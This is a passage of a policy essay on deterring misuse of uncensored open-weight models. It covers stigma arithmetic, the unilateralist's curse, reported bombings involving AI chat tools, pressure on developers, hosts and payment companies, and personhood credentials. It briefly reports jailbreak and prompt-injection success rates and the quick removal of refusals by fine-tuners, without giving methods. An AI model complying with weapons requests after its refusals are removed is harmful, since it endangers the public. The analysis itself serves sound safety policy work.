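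Far more people would recoil from helping to kill thousands than from lying about a die roll to get an extra dollar, so weapons requests must be much rarer than such lies. But the experiments measured the average behaviour of students and other mostly ordinary people, and the danger comes from a few people who are very different from the average. Someone who believes that God or history demands an attack may feel guilty for not carrying it out, and that guilt would be a reason to ask a model for help.

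Private users of uncensored models are not a random sample of the public either. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026) reports that extremists are increasingly turning to such models, citing findings by the counterterrorism centre where Samuel Hunter works. The committee's page gives no numbers, and novelists and security researchers use these models too. Still, estimating the danger from the general public's habits would probably produce too low a figure.

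Even a very large experiment could not rule out a danger this rare. Suppose researchers could offer real weapons help to all 44,390 people in the studies that Abeler and colleagues combined, and every one of them refused. By the usual statistical standard, the researchers could rule out only acceptance rates above about 1 in 15,000. In a population of a million, up to 67 people might still accept.

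### One in a million, a million times

The number of people who could act matters as much as how scrupulous each of them is. Let N be the number of people and p the chance that any one of them asks for weapons help in some period, such as a year. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody asks is (1 − p)^N, and the chance that at least one person asks is

1 − (1 − p)^N

The figures below are invented to illustrate the formula. In the first row, the nine actors represent the nuclear-armed states, and the act is using a nuclear weapon.

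| Actors (N) | Chance that each acts (p) | Expected number who act | Chance that at least one acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | Over 99.99% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |

Each person in the third row is a thousand times less likely to act than each of the nine states, yet the chance that somebody acts is about 70 times higher. A norm that made everyone ten times less likely to ask would be a great success, but there would still be a 9.5% chance that somebody did. The conviction of a few leaders can protect a world with nine nuclear-armed states, but here a million people would all have to share that conviction.

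A stigma is also unlikely to affect everyone equally. Suppose that 990,000 of the million can be shamed and the other 10,000 are indifferent to shame. Each person in the large group has a 1 in 10 million chance of asking, and each person in the small group has a 9 in 100,000 chance. The expected number of requests is about 0.1 from the large group and 0.9 from the small one, so the total is again about 1 and the chance of at least one request is 63%. If a stigma stopped everyone in the large group from asking, the chance would fall only to 59%. Halving the risk in the small group instead would lower it to 42%, but a stigma could not do this because the people in that group are indifferent to shame.

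A defender of the stigma could object that the chance of at least one request is the wrong measure. In the second row of the table, a tenfold fall in p would lower that chance only from almost 100% to 63%, but it would cut the expected number of requests from ten to one. If each request could lead to an attack, preventing nine of them would be well worth doing, which is a good reason to value a norm that stops many people but not everyone. This reasoning does not apply to the split population, where the stigma prevents only a tenth of the expected requests.

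The assumption that people act independently is also unrealistic. A widely reported attack may inspire imitators, and a new model may tempt many people at once. Suppose that in half of all years nobody is tempted, and in the other half each person's chance of asking is 2 in a million. The long-run average is still one request a year, but the chance of at least one in a given year falls from 63% to 43%. The requests are also more likely to come in clusters, which might be harder for the police to deal with.

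Finally, a request may not lead to a working weapon. The model may give a wrong answer, and even with a correct one the person would need materials, equipment, skill and time. If only one request in a thousand led to a working weapon, the 63% chance of at least one request would become about a 0.1% chance of at least one weapon. But nobody knows the true success rate, and it may rise as open models improve. Stigma has no effect on that rate, but better safeguards on materials could lower it.

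### Publication needs only one willing person

A request for weapons help endangers others only if the person succeeds, but a fine-tuner who publishes a dangerous model makes it available to everyone. The same formula applies to publishers, even if they all mean well, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

Sometimes several people can each do something that affects everyone, such as publishing a discovery. Each wants to do it only if it would benefit the world. Each estimates the benefit, which may come out too high or too low, and acts if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic person then decides for everyone, because it takes only one to publish. The more people there are, the further the highest estimate is likely to be above the truth. Bostrom and colleagues call the resulting excess of harmful actions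 the unilateralist's curse.

In their example, the action is harmful, with a true value of −1, and people's errors in judging it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person alone would mistakenly go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50% with four people and 58% with five. Uncensored models have far more producers, and 10a Labs counted 1,055 accounts. If each account independently judged whether to publish a model with a true value of −3, any given account would mistakenly publish it only about once in 740 decisions, but the chance that at least one would publish it is about 76%.

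Bostrom and colleagues' main historical case is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and all had kept it secret. The staff of The Progressive, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it. They believed that secrecy let a small elite decide nuclear policy, and that publishing the secret was worth the risk of helping other countries build the bomb. They acted openly and appear to have been motivated by conscience. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann makes a similar case for removing refusals, because he too fears what a powerful few will do with knowledge they keep secret.

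Conscience therefore will not prevent the curse if people simply do what they think best. They would also need to follow what Bostrom and colleagues call the principle of conformity, which means being more reluctant to act when others could also act and have not. One way to follow it is to act only if the expected benefit exceeds a threshold that rises with the number of people who could act. In a version of their model where good and bad actions are equally likely, the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and about 1 for four. Fine-tuners could apply such a rule without knowing who the others are or revealing their own names, so it does not depend on reputation, but someone who wants to cause harm would ignore it.

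An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects that history does not support the principle, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. People who acted against prevailing opinion have often turned out to be right. This is a serious objection to a general rule of deference, but a weaker one to a narrow rule for models that could help someone kill thousands, because one mistaken release could outweigh the benefits of many others and the publisher could not recall the copies.

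### Being found out later

The prospect of later discovery could strongly deter someone with a lot to lose. In the earlier invented example, a private user with a valuable reputation would hold back if the chance of exposure were above 1%. But this works only if the person thinks about that chance when asking and expects to be around to suffer the disgrace.

Neither may be true of an attacker. In May 2025 a car bomb damaged a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, injured four people and killed the main suspect. NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program to help plan attack* (2025) reports that investigators found records of him researching explosives in an AI chat application. He was already dead, so the discovery could no longer harm him. This was the second such case that year. Officials had earlier said that a soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck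 in Las Vegas used ChatGPT, among other tools, to plan the explosion.

An expert quoted by the German broadcaster DW told a UK parliamentary inquiry that court filings and forensic reports increasingly include conversations in which suspects asked language models for bomb-making instructions or for approval of their views. The Las Vegas case involved a commercial service, and companies that run such services may hold their own records. Someone who uses a local model leaves no records with a company, so investigators would usually need another reason to search the computer.

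That reason often comes from other people, as it did in a recent Pennsylvania case. In September 2026 the FBI arrested a 21-year-old man whom prosecutors accuse of preparing an attack in support of ISIS. He has not been convicted, and the reports do not mention any use of AI. Israel National News' *Pennsylvania man charged over alleged ISIS attack plot* reports that someone close to him told the authorities in March that he was ordering packages and hiding them from his parents. JNS's *Pennsylvania man arrested in alleged ISIS-linked terror plot* says that an anonymous tip led the FBI to start watching him again. His Telegram messages and the contents of his laptop then became part of the case against him.

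If the allegations are true, he risked detection in several of the ways a private local user can: he talked online, ordered things that made someone close to him suspicious, and owned a laptop that investigators could search. But he was easier to find than a first-time plotter with no record would be. The FBI had known about him since 2023, when he was a minor, and a probation officer had reported finding what looked like an ISIS flag among his possessions.

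Tips can also be wrong. FOX 10 Phoenix's *'Picking off people'* describes a 27-year-old Arizona man whom prosecutors charged in October 2026 with making a terrorist threat. They say he described plans to attack a place of worship. His lawyer says the accusation comes from a former guest with a grudge, and that the FBI searched the man's home and devices in September and found no evidence of terrorism. The judge let the case go forward but said the evidence relied heavily on hearsay, and set bail at $100,000 instead of the $500,000 prosecutors had requested. A stigma that made people quicker to report acquaintances would probably produce more cases like this as well as more genuine warnings.

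### Helpers and acquaintances

The strongest objection to the arithmetic is that it treats each plotter as acting alone. Many plotters need other people, and a stigma may affect those people even if it doesn't affect the plotter. In the Palm Springs case, police arrested a second man on suspicion of supplying large amounts of chemicals for the bomb. Whatever the first man learned from an AI program, he still needed materials, and prosecutors say he got them from someone who could have refused or called the police.

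Suppose a plot needs three helpers, and each person approached has a 50% chance of helping and keeping quiet. The chance that all three do is 12.5%. If stronger stigma lowers each person's chance to 40%, the combined chance falls to 6.4%. A modest change in ordinary people's attitudes thus cuts the risk almost by half. But if a model can do the work of one helper, the plotter needs only two people, and the chance rises to 16%, higher than before the stigma grew stronger. The stronger stigma would still be worth having, since without it the chance would be 25%.

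Acquaintances who take no part in a plot can also report it if they learn of it. But stigma may make them less likely to learn of it, because people are more careful to hide what others find disgraceful. Suppose that 40% of plotters tell somebody and 30% of those they tell go to the police, so the police learn of 12% of plots. If a stronger stigma raises the share who report to 50% but reduces the share of plotters who talk to 24%, the police will still learn of only 12%. A stronger stigma increases detection only if it raises the share of acquaintances who report by a larger factor than it reduces the share of plotters who talk.

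Plotters who use models may also confide in fewer people. In *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, Varga (2026) lists the usual ways officials find extremists: intercepting communications, monitoring social media, assessing threatening behaviour and receiving reports from people who know them. He suggests that these may no longer be enough when someone is radicalised in conversation with an AI. A lonely person who once looked for encouragement in a chat room, where an informant might be reading, can now get it from a model at home.

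Prosecutions cannot show how often plotters confide in others, because police are more likely to discover those who do. A better study would start from completed attacks and record how many attackers had told someone beforehand, what they had said and whether that person had reported it. A norm that encouraged reporting could prevent a good number of attacks if many attackers had told people who stayed silent, but it would do little if most had told nobody.

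## Pressure on developers, hosts and payment companies

Nobody can shame an anonymous user, but that user depends on publicly known companies. One company trained the original model, and another stores the altered version for download. People without a powerful computer may pay a third to run it for them. Public disapproval may persuade these companies to stop supplying what the user wants.

Companies meet most of the conditions for a reputational sanction, since their products are public and their names are valuable. But their customers may not disapprove, and the companies may no longer control the model by the time anyone complains.

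### Four companies at the source

More than a thousand accounts produce uncensored models, but most of these models are modified versions of those released by a few developers. 10a Labs traced 57% of the modified models it found to Western developers and 38% to Chinese ones. Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Mistral's models made up 84% of the Western share, and Alibaba's Qwen made up 80% of the Chinese share. These four companies therefore supplied the base for roughly three-quarters of the modified models, which gives campaigners four main targets, compared with nine nuclear-armed states.

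However, fine-tuners can switch to another developer's models. The share of new uncensored uploads based on Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed near half. 10a Labs attributes this to the wide availability of Qwen, not to any preference for Chinese models. If Meta stopped releasing weights, fine-tuners would probably use whatever model became popular next.

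A developer has the most power just before release, when it can still keep the weights to itself. In 2025, OpenAI briefly delayed its first open-weight language model since 2019, citing safety concerns, according to the Centre for Future Generations. But one company's caution does not bind the others. The same think tank reports that Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek released the weights of a model that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure whether a model can help with such weapons, so DeepSeek's model may have been less dangerous than its scores suggest, but DeepSeek didn't need anyone's permission to release it.

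### Rules that developers cannot enforce

Many developers also publish rules about what people may do with their models. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the rules of 30 developers, 12 of which release the weights of their main models. All 30 prohibited illegal content, but only seven specifically mentioned weapons, while 26 mentioned misinformation or disinformation. Klyman thinks some developers may be responding more to political and reputational risk than to the likely harm. If so, criticism does influence developers, but by 2024 they had faced more of it about misinformation than about weapons.

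A licence that forbids using a model for help with weapons states a norm that can influence people even when nobody enforces it. Klyman expects businesses to comply because they fear lawsuits, and most individuals don't want to break the rule anyway. But developers of open models can rarely check whether people comply. The law is also unclear, because these licences rely on copyright and courts may decide that copyright does not cover a model's weights. On average, the open developers prohibited more uses than the closed ones (24.5 against 20). One explanation Klyman offers is that a prohibition is little burden to a developer that cannot enforce it.

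Licences can shift blame from an identifiable company to anonymous users. Meta's Llama licences made users responsible for what they did with the models and required them to protect Meta against third-party claims. Mistral's terms of service prohibited weapons content, but it released the weights of its Mixtral 8x7B model under a licence with no restrictions on use, so the ban covered only the users it could monitor.

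### Grading developers in public

In September 2025 the US government publicly criticised an open-weight developer by name. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises tests by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). When testers used a common technique for getting around refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. One of the four American models in the evaluation, gpt-oss, was also open-weight, so openness alone does not seem to explain the difference.

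There is little sign that the criticism made DeepSeek fix the problem. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found in May that DeepSeek's newer V4-Pro refused direct requests for dangerous help but still had a publicly known weakness from an earlier model. DeepSeek may have made other improvements that this test could not detect.

DeepSeek's customers and government also had reasons to discount CAISI's findings. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented the evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". CAISI also criticised DeepSeek's models for their cost and for repeating Chinese Communist Party narratives, so a Chinese reader could dismiss the safety finding as part of a rival's sales pitch. The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) reported the criticism alongside the growing global popularity of Chinese models. CAISI found that downloads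 of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Most of this growth came before the evaluation, so it shows that DeepSeek had already won many users, not that customers ignored the findings.

Government test results may even attract users who don't care whether a model refuses requests. In a later CAISI evaluation, published by NIST, V4 Pro correctly answered 90% of the questions in a difficult science test, only one percentage point below Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

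A private ranking is harder to dismiss as American trade policy. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, grades AI companies with the stated aim of "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Its latest ranking, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), appeared in July. The seven graders, who included a Chinese professor, gave failing grades to one company each from the United States, China and Europe. The table shows the results for five companies that release open-weight models.

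| Company | Grade in winter 2025 | Grade in summer 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | D | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | No |

The grades cover much more than help with weapons, including whistleblowing policies and military contracts. The graders relied mainly on public documents and the survey, so a company that keeps quiet about its safety work tends to score badly even if the work is good. DeepSeek's fall from D to F may therefore partly reflect its silence.

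The ranking's influence on companies seems modest so far. Cumming (2025) announced for the institute in December that five companies had taken part in its survey for the first time. Five answered again in 2026, although xAI dropped out. Meta climbed from sixth place to fourth and published a more detailed safety framework, but the institute notes that legal deadlines in Europe and the United States were approaching, which may have mattered more to Meta than its grade. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that companies at the top of the ranking, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

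Investors could make a company more sensitive to criticism. NIST notes that in January 2026 Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, became the first major Chinese AI developer to sell shares to the public, with a market value of $7 billion. Unlike Alibaba and DeepSeek, Z.ai answered the institute's survey, but its grade fell in the first edition after the sale.

Chinese developers probably care more about what Beijing thinks. The institute found that their ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than their own safety efforts, and its graders called deferring to government on extreme risks "complete passivity". But that deference also suggests that Beijing could influence these companies. Klyman reports that Chinese guidance from February 2024 lists 31 risks that developers of AI services must guard against. If Beijing required developers to test whether their models help with weapons before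 releasing the weights, DeepSeek would have a stronger reason to run those tests than another failing grade could give it.

### What customers want from a safe model

Paying customers may push developers to fix dangers to the customers themselves. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a newer ranking by the company Gray Swan, which tests, among other things, how easily attackers can take control of a model by hiding instructions in what it reads. These attacks succeeded 94.3% of the time against one of Nvidia's open models and 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A business using the Nvidia model could lose money or data, so it has good reason to choose another. But the business would lose nothing if a stranger used the same model to get help with a weapon.

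Rankings can also reward developers for the wrong improvement. *The Safety Divide*, a study by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism, tested 17 open models. Microsoft's Phi-4 got the best overall score, 84 out of 100, and Google's Gemma-3 got the worst, 57. These figures exclude OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which scored 99 largely because it refused nearly every request. The ADL calls the study exploratory and scored answers partly by searching for keywords. More importantly, it tested the models as their developers released them. A developer could raise its score by training its model to refuse more often, but a fine-tuner can remove those refusals within minutes. Critics would do better to ask what dangerous material the developer left in the training data, because knowledge a model never learned is harder to add than refusals are to remove.

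### Hugging Face and its buyer

A host such as Hugging Face keeps some control after a model's release, because it can delete the file at any time or make it harder for new users to find. Hugging Face also has a lot to lose. Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion, about 86 times its revenue (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*). That implies revenue of only about $150 million, so most of the price must be for future growth, which depends on developers continuing to use the site. A scandal over a model helping someone make weapons, or a reputation for censorship, could drive some of them away.

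Hugging Face seems to judge models more by their declared purpose than by what they can do. In 2026 it took down a model marketed for cyberattacks but continued to host thousands whose makers had only removed the refusals. The International AI Safety Report, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and cited by Michigan Public, says that hosts can limit access to models specifically trained for harmful purposes. Such a rule protects lawful uses, but hosts may struggle to apply it. Klyman cites research showing that Hugging Face and GitHub had difficulty enforcing their own rules across thousands of models, many of which came with separate restrictions from their developers.

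Nvidia cannot change these rules until it completes its purchase of Hugging Face, which it expects to do in the first half of 2027, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has promised that Hugging Face will remain open across models, software frameworks, clouds and computing platforms. This should reassure Nvidia's competitors, but it does not settle what will happen to uncensored models. Nvidia might be stricter than the present owners, since a scandal at Hugging Face would also damage its much larger chip business. But it also has commercial reasons to leave the rules alone, since it sells the graphics cards that people use to run models at home and publishes open models itself.

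Stricter rules at Hugging Face would also not affect another major source of these models. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, has its own library of models to download. Of the applications in the 10a Labs study, 43% mentioned Ollama in their public instructions, while 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. A single family of uncensored models was used in 30% of the applications, mainly because Ollama's library offers it by default. Ollama could probably inconvenience more application developers by removing that family than Hugging Face could by deleting hundreds of obscure models.

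### Companies that sell uncensored access

Some people use uncensored models through a paid service instead of running them at home. Venice.ai offers 144 models for text, images, video and audio. According to 10a Labs, its catalogue includes models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google alongside explicitly uncensored ones. One uncensored model costs 20 cents per million tokens (word fragments) that a customer sends. Critics could therefore pressure Venice through its suppliers. If Anthropic or Google disliked the association, it could try to make Venice remove the uncensored models as a condition of doing business.

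Venice can switch off a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall the uncensored model it commissioned from a well-known fine-tuner. 10a Labs found 73 repackaged copies of that model on Hugging Face, about 30 times the average for an uncensored original. It also found 77 public projects that used either the model or Venice's service, including at least one imitation of WormGPT. If Venice shut off the model, projects that relied on its service would stop working, but those with their own copy could continue.

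Closing such services might also make dangerous users harder to find. A company that runs a model for its customers can block requests for weapons help, and it may have records that the police can ask for. A customer who loses access may download a copy and run it privately on their own computer. For weapons help, campaigners would therefore achieve more by pressing sellers to block these requests than by driving the sellers out of business. This assumes that sellers are willing to check how their models are used, since a service that promised never to check anything would be little better for public safety than a download.

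### Card companies and Civitai

Payment companies can put pressure on a business without persuading its customers of anything. Civitai, a website where people share models that generate images, tightened its rules on sexual content in April 2025 because card processors demanded it. Its processor still stopped handling card payments for the site in May because Civitai continued to allow explicit AI-generated images. Civitai then banned models and images that depicted real people, which it said was necessary to continue talks with other payment providers. The United States had also just passed a law against publishing intimate images without consent, which may have contributed to the ban.

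The pressure led Civitai to change its rules within weeks. But the technology news site 404 Media reported in July that users had already moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, which did not depend on the same payment processor.

Payment companies would have even less influence over models that can help with weapons, because most uncensored models are free to download and there is no payment to block. A card processor could still hurt a commercial seller such as Venice.

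### Curious users and determined ones

Pressure on companies deters people who are mildly interested in a model more than those who badly want it. Suppose that 1,000 curious people and 10 people planning an attack are looking for the same model, and that 80% of each group would get it from Hugging Face. Suppose also that if Hugging Face removes it, 70% of those curious people give up, but only 5% of the plotters do. The removal then stops 560 curious people and, on average, 0.4 plotters. A campaign could report that the number of users fell by about 55%, even though almost all the plotters still got the model.

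These numbers are invented, and they may understate how much removing a model hinders plotters. Some violent people act on impulse, and an extra hour of searching might make one of them give up. Others might download the wrong file or expose themselves by asking for help on a forum. A host that removes a dangerous model still does some good, but it should not judge its success by the fall in downloads.

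Timing matters as much as determination. If a developer withdrew a model as popular as gpt-oss-120b ten days after its release, people would already have downloaded it about a million times, and any of them could share the file. Deciding not to publish the model would have prevented all of those downloads.

Pressure is therefore most useful before a model is released, when no copies have spread. Even then it may only cause a delay, because another developer may publish an equally capable model a few months later. The delay could still be valuable if governments used it to tighten controls on the materials needed for a weapon, or if researchers used it to find better ways of keeping dangerous knowledge out of models.

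### Who should decide

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann complains that a small group of companies decides what is acceptable, and his complaint applies to this whole approach. Nobody elected Hugging Face or a card processor to make moral judgements, and people who lose a lawful tool may have nowhere to appeal. Klyman observes that developers alone decide what counts as acceptable use and rarely explain how they enforce their rules. Developers can also change those rules at will. In January 2024 OpenAI reportedly deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses to make it easier to work with armed forces.

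Pressure on these companies can also harm lawful users. Klyman cites a study of seven major developers, none of which fully exempted researchers from its usage rules, so researchers who tested a model for dangerous behaviour risked losing access to it. Security specialists and novelists could also lose access to models they use if hosts banned every model that doesn't refuse requests.

One reply is that these companies cannot avoid making a judgement. If Hugging Face hosts a model deliberately trained to help with weapons, it has decided that the model is acceptable. The objection is much stronger against a broad ban on uncensored models than against a narrow rule on deliberate weapons training, which would affect few lawful users. Hosts could make a narrow rule fairer by publishing it, giving reasons for each removal and letting an outside body hear appeals. Legislators could also define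 the prohibited training, so that companies would enforce a public decision.

If people can easily publish a model elsewhere, a host that removes it does little to stop someone who wants help with a weapon. The host's defenders might cite the same alternatives to argue that it isn't censoring anyone. A company can keep a model from determined people only if they have few alternatives, which is also when its mistakes do the most harm to lawful users. US Justice Department officials have asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, NDTV reports. They were concerned about competition, but a company with that much control over distribution would also have more power to decide which models people could find.

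## Lasting pseudonyms, traceable models and checks by suppliers

A host can delete an altered model and close the account that uploaded it, but the account's owner can open another within minutes. To address such disposable names, Friedman and Resnick propose either charging for each new one or giving each person one name that they can't replace.

### Charging for a new name

In their game, a player gains one point by defecting. An entry fee larger than that gain removes the temptation to defect and return under another name, so established players can safely trust newcomers. A fee is also less wasteful than a slow registration process, because the money goes to someone, whereas the time spent registering is lost.

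Charging for new names is difficult because people value money differently. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a unit of money is worth one point to poorer players and 0.01 points to richer ones. The average player stays for ten rounds and can expect about ten points if everyone cooperates. A player who defects has a 90% chance of still being in the game next round, and would then have to pay the fee again to get a new name. The table shows the effects of three possible fees.

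| Fee | Cost to a poorer player | Would they join? | Cost to a richer player | Would it stop them defecting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 points | Yes | 0.02 points | No |
| 9 | 9 points | Yes, just | 0.09 points | No |
| 112 | 112 points | No | 1.12 points | Yes |

Any fee above 10 keeps poorer players out, and only a fee above about 111 deters richer ones, so any fee high enough to deter richer players also excludes poorer ones. Friedman and Resnick add that the best fee may exclude some people and still fail to deter the wealthiest.

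A host that charged for accounts would have the same difficulty. A student with one harmless experiment to publish might not pay $100, while a company that sells uncensored models could easily afford it. Someone planning a mass killing would be as willing to pay as the company, whatever their income, because they want the result far more than the money, and they may need to pay only once.

### A pseudonym that nobody can replace

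Friedman and Resnick prefer what they call a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. An intermediary gives each person at most one pseudonym for a "social arena", which might be one auction site or a group of forums. Other members don't learn the owner's legal name, but the owner can't replace a pseudonym that has a bad reputation with a new one.

The intermediary has to know who is applying so that it can refuse a second request, but it doesn't have to know which pseudonym it has approved. Friedman and Resnick explain this with an envelope and carbon paper. The applicant types the pseudonym on a sheet, seals it in an envelope with the carbon paper and signs the outside with their real name. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before and signs the unopened envelope. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the sheet inside, so the applicant has a signed pseudonym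 that the intermediary has never seen.

Computers can do this with a blind signature. In a toy version, the intermediary signs a number by raising it to a secret power, 7, and keeping the remainder after dividing by 33. Anyone can check the signature by cubing it and dividing by 33, because the remainder will be the original number.

An applicant whose pseudonym is 17 picks a random number, 2, and multiplies 17 by the cube of 2. This gives 136, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. The intermediary signs the 4 and sends back 16. The applicant divides 16 by 2 and gets 8, which is a valid signature for 17 because 8 cubed is 512, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 33. The intermediary has seen only 4 and 16. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so nobody can work out the secret power used to sign.

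In the game, these identifiers restore full cooperation, apart from occasional mistakes. Players defect against anyone without one and otherwise follow the simple rule that works when names are fixed, so everybody takes an identifier and keeps it. Nobody is too poor to take part, and the average payoff returns to about 1 point, compared with 0.947 when new names are free and a tenth of the players leave each round.

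In the earlier invented example, the owner of a new handle gained 10 by publishing a model and lost nothing by abandoning the name. If the name were irreplaceable and access to the host were worth 50 to its owner, the expected loss would be 0.9 × 1 × 50, or 45, enough to deter them. Someone who valued publishing the model at 100 would still do it.

Friedman and Resnick acknowledge that an intermediary that sees a new pseudonym appear just after somebody applied can guess whose it is, so cautious applicants should wait a while before using theirs. They also acknowledge that a person can obtain extra pseudonyms by borrowing other people's identities. They expect most people to refuse such requests, but an attacker may need only one relative who agrees.

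If each hosting site were its own arena, a fine-tuner banned from one site could start over on another. A single arena for all hosts would prevent this, but it would also connect activities that people have good reasons to keep apart. Friedman and Resnick mention a seller of sex toys who also sells children's toys. Similarly, a fine-tuner who publishes models for both erotic fiction and medical research might not want hospitals to know about the fiction.

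### Personhood credentials

In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) develop the same idea in response to AI systems that can pass for people online. A personhood credential lets someone prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing anything else. An issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential, after a check that includes an offline step, such as appearing in person or showing a physical document. The holder's device then proves that it has a valid credential without disclosing which one, and the holder gets a separate pseudonym for each service.

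A website could use this to stop a banned user from coming back without learning who that user is. But Adler and colleagues also require that nobody can link a user's pseudonyms on different websites, even if the websites and the issuer pool their records. A ban from Hugging Face would therefore not follow a fine-tuner to another host. The police couldn't use the credential to find the person either. In the terms of *Anonymity, Pseudonymity and Deliberation*, the credential makes a name durable but leaves it unconnected and untraceable.

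Adler and colleagues also favour having several issuers, so that no single institution controls who can take part online. Someone with credentials from two issuers might be able to return once after a ban. That seems acceptable for the sake of avoiding a monopoly, since banned users can now return any number of times.

The largest deployment is World, which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded in 2019. It scans people's irises with a device called an orb. World had scanned about 12 million people when it launched in the United States in April 2025, according to Fortune (2025), which also reported privacy concerns and government crackdowns in several countries. A year later it had 18 million users, who had used their credentials 150 million times, according to Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics*. Tinder accepts the credential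 in the United States, and Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World now offers its tools to banks. But the project has struggled to demonstrate revenue and has laid off staff, Biometric Update reports.

To keep out a banned fine-tuner, a host would need to know that each human appears only once in its system, but many of these uses don't require that. World Foundation, the non-profit behind the project, distinguishes it from showing that a human is present, that the same human has returned or that a human approved an action. A video call, for example, needs to show that a human is present, to guard against faked faces. The cryptographic theory is also still young. In *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026) describe their work as beginning the study of a rigorous foundation for it.

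European governments are building a more official alternative, the digital identity wallet, which EU law requires every member state to offer by 24 December 2026. But a Latvian official said in early December that practically no country would meet the deadline, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet deadline nears as Europe’s rollout picture remains uneven* reported in September that Italy, France and Finland were furthest ahead, while Sweden did not expect to release a wallet before 2028.

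The wallets let people disclose one fact at a time. For example, users can prove that they are over 18 without giving a name or date of birth, as The Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026) explains. But proof of age does not show that someone has only one account, so a host would also need the wallet to supply a lasting pseudonym. Using a wallet is also voluntary, and the law forbids putting people who decline at a disadvantage, which may limit how far a European host could insist on one.

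### Credentials for uploads and downloads

A host could ask for a personhood credential when someone uploads a model. This would affect a fairly small group, since 10a Labs found just over a thousand accounts that produced uncensored models. The host could then stop a banned fine-tuner from returning, and other users would know that someone with a bad record couldn't simply switch to a new handle. Neither effect would prevent a first offence, and the threat of losing a handle wouldn't deter a fine-tuner who planned to release one dangerous model and never publish again.

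Requiring a credential at download would affect far more people and achieve less. The host would know that a person had downloaded a copy, but not what they later asked it. A single downloader could also let others avoid the check by sharing the file. If 300 verified people downloaded a model and each had a 1% chance of posting it where no credential was required, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one of them would post it.

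Developers could make better use of such checks before they publish the weights. Casper and colleagues describe staged releases, in which a developer first gives a model to a small group, or keeps part of it on the company's own servers, and watches for unexpected uses. During this stage, the developer can find out who is using the model and can still withdraw it.

### South Korea's real-name rule

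South Korea tried a much blunter policy in 2007, when it began requiring large websites to verify the identity of anyone who posted a comment. Users could still appear under a nickname, but the site's operator knew who they were. The aim was to discourage abuse by making people answerable for what they wrote.

The rule reduced participation more clearly than it improved the quality of discussion. It also led companies to collect the personal details of much of the population. In July 2011 hackers stole information on about 35 million users from SK Communications, which ran two of the country's most popular sites. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down in August 2012. It found that the rule had not brought enough public benefit to justify restricting free speech, and that users had moved to foreign websites, where the rule did not apply.

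Other evidence also suggests that identification puts people off. *Anonymity, Pseudonymity and Deliberation* cites experiments and observational studies in which stricter identification tended to reduce participation in online forums. Identifying the users of models would put off people such as security researchers whose employers might misunderstand their work, and dissidents who use a local model because they don't trust companies with their questions.

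A personhood credential would avoid the worst of this, because the host would hold no names for hackers to steal. But people may not believe the promise that nobody can trace them, and Adler and colleagues warn that free expression depends on their believing it. Some people will lack the documents or refuse the eye scan. The Korean court's point about foreign websites also applies to hosts. Uncensored models are already spread across several platforms, so a strict host would lose some uploads to a lax one.

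A credential for uploads therefore seems worth trying, provided that it hides the uploader's legal name. The case for requiring one from every downloader is weak, because it would burden millions of lawful users and a determined person could still get a copy from someone else.

### Tracing a model to its parent

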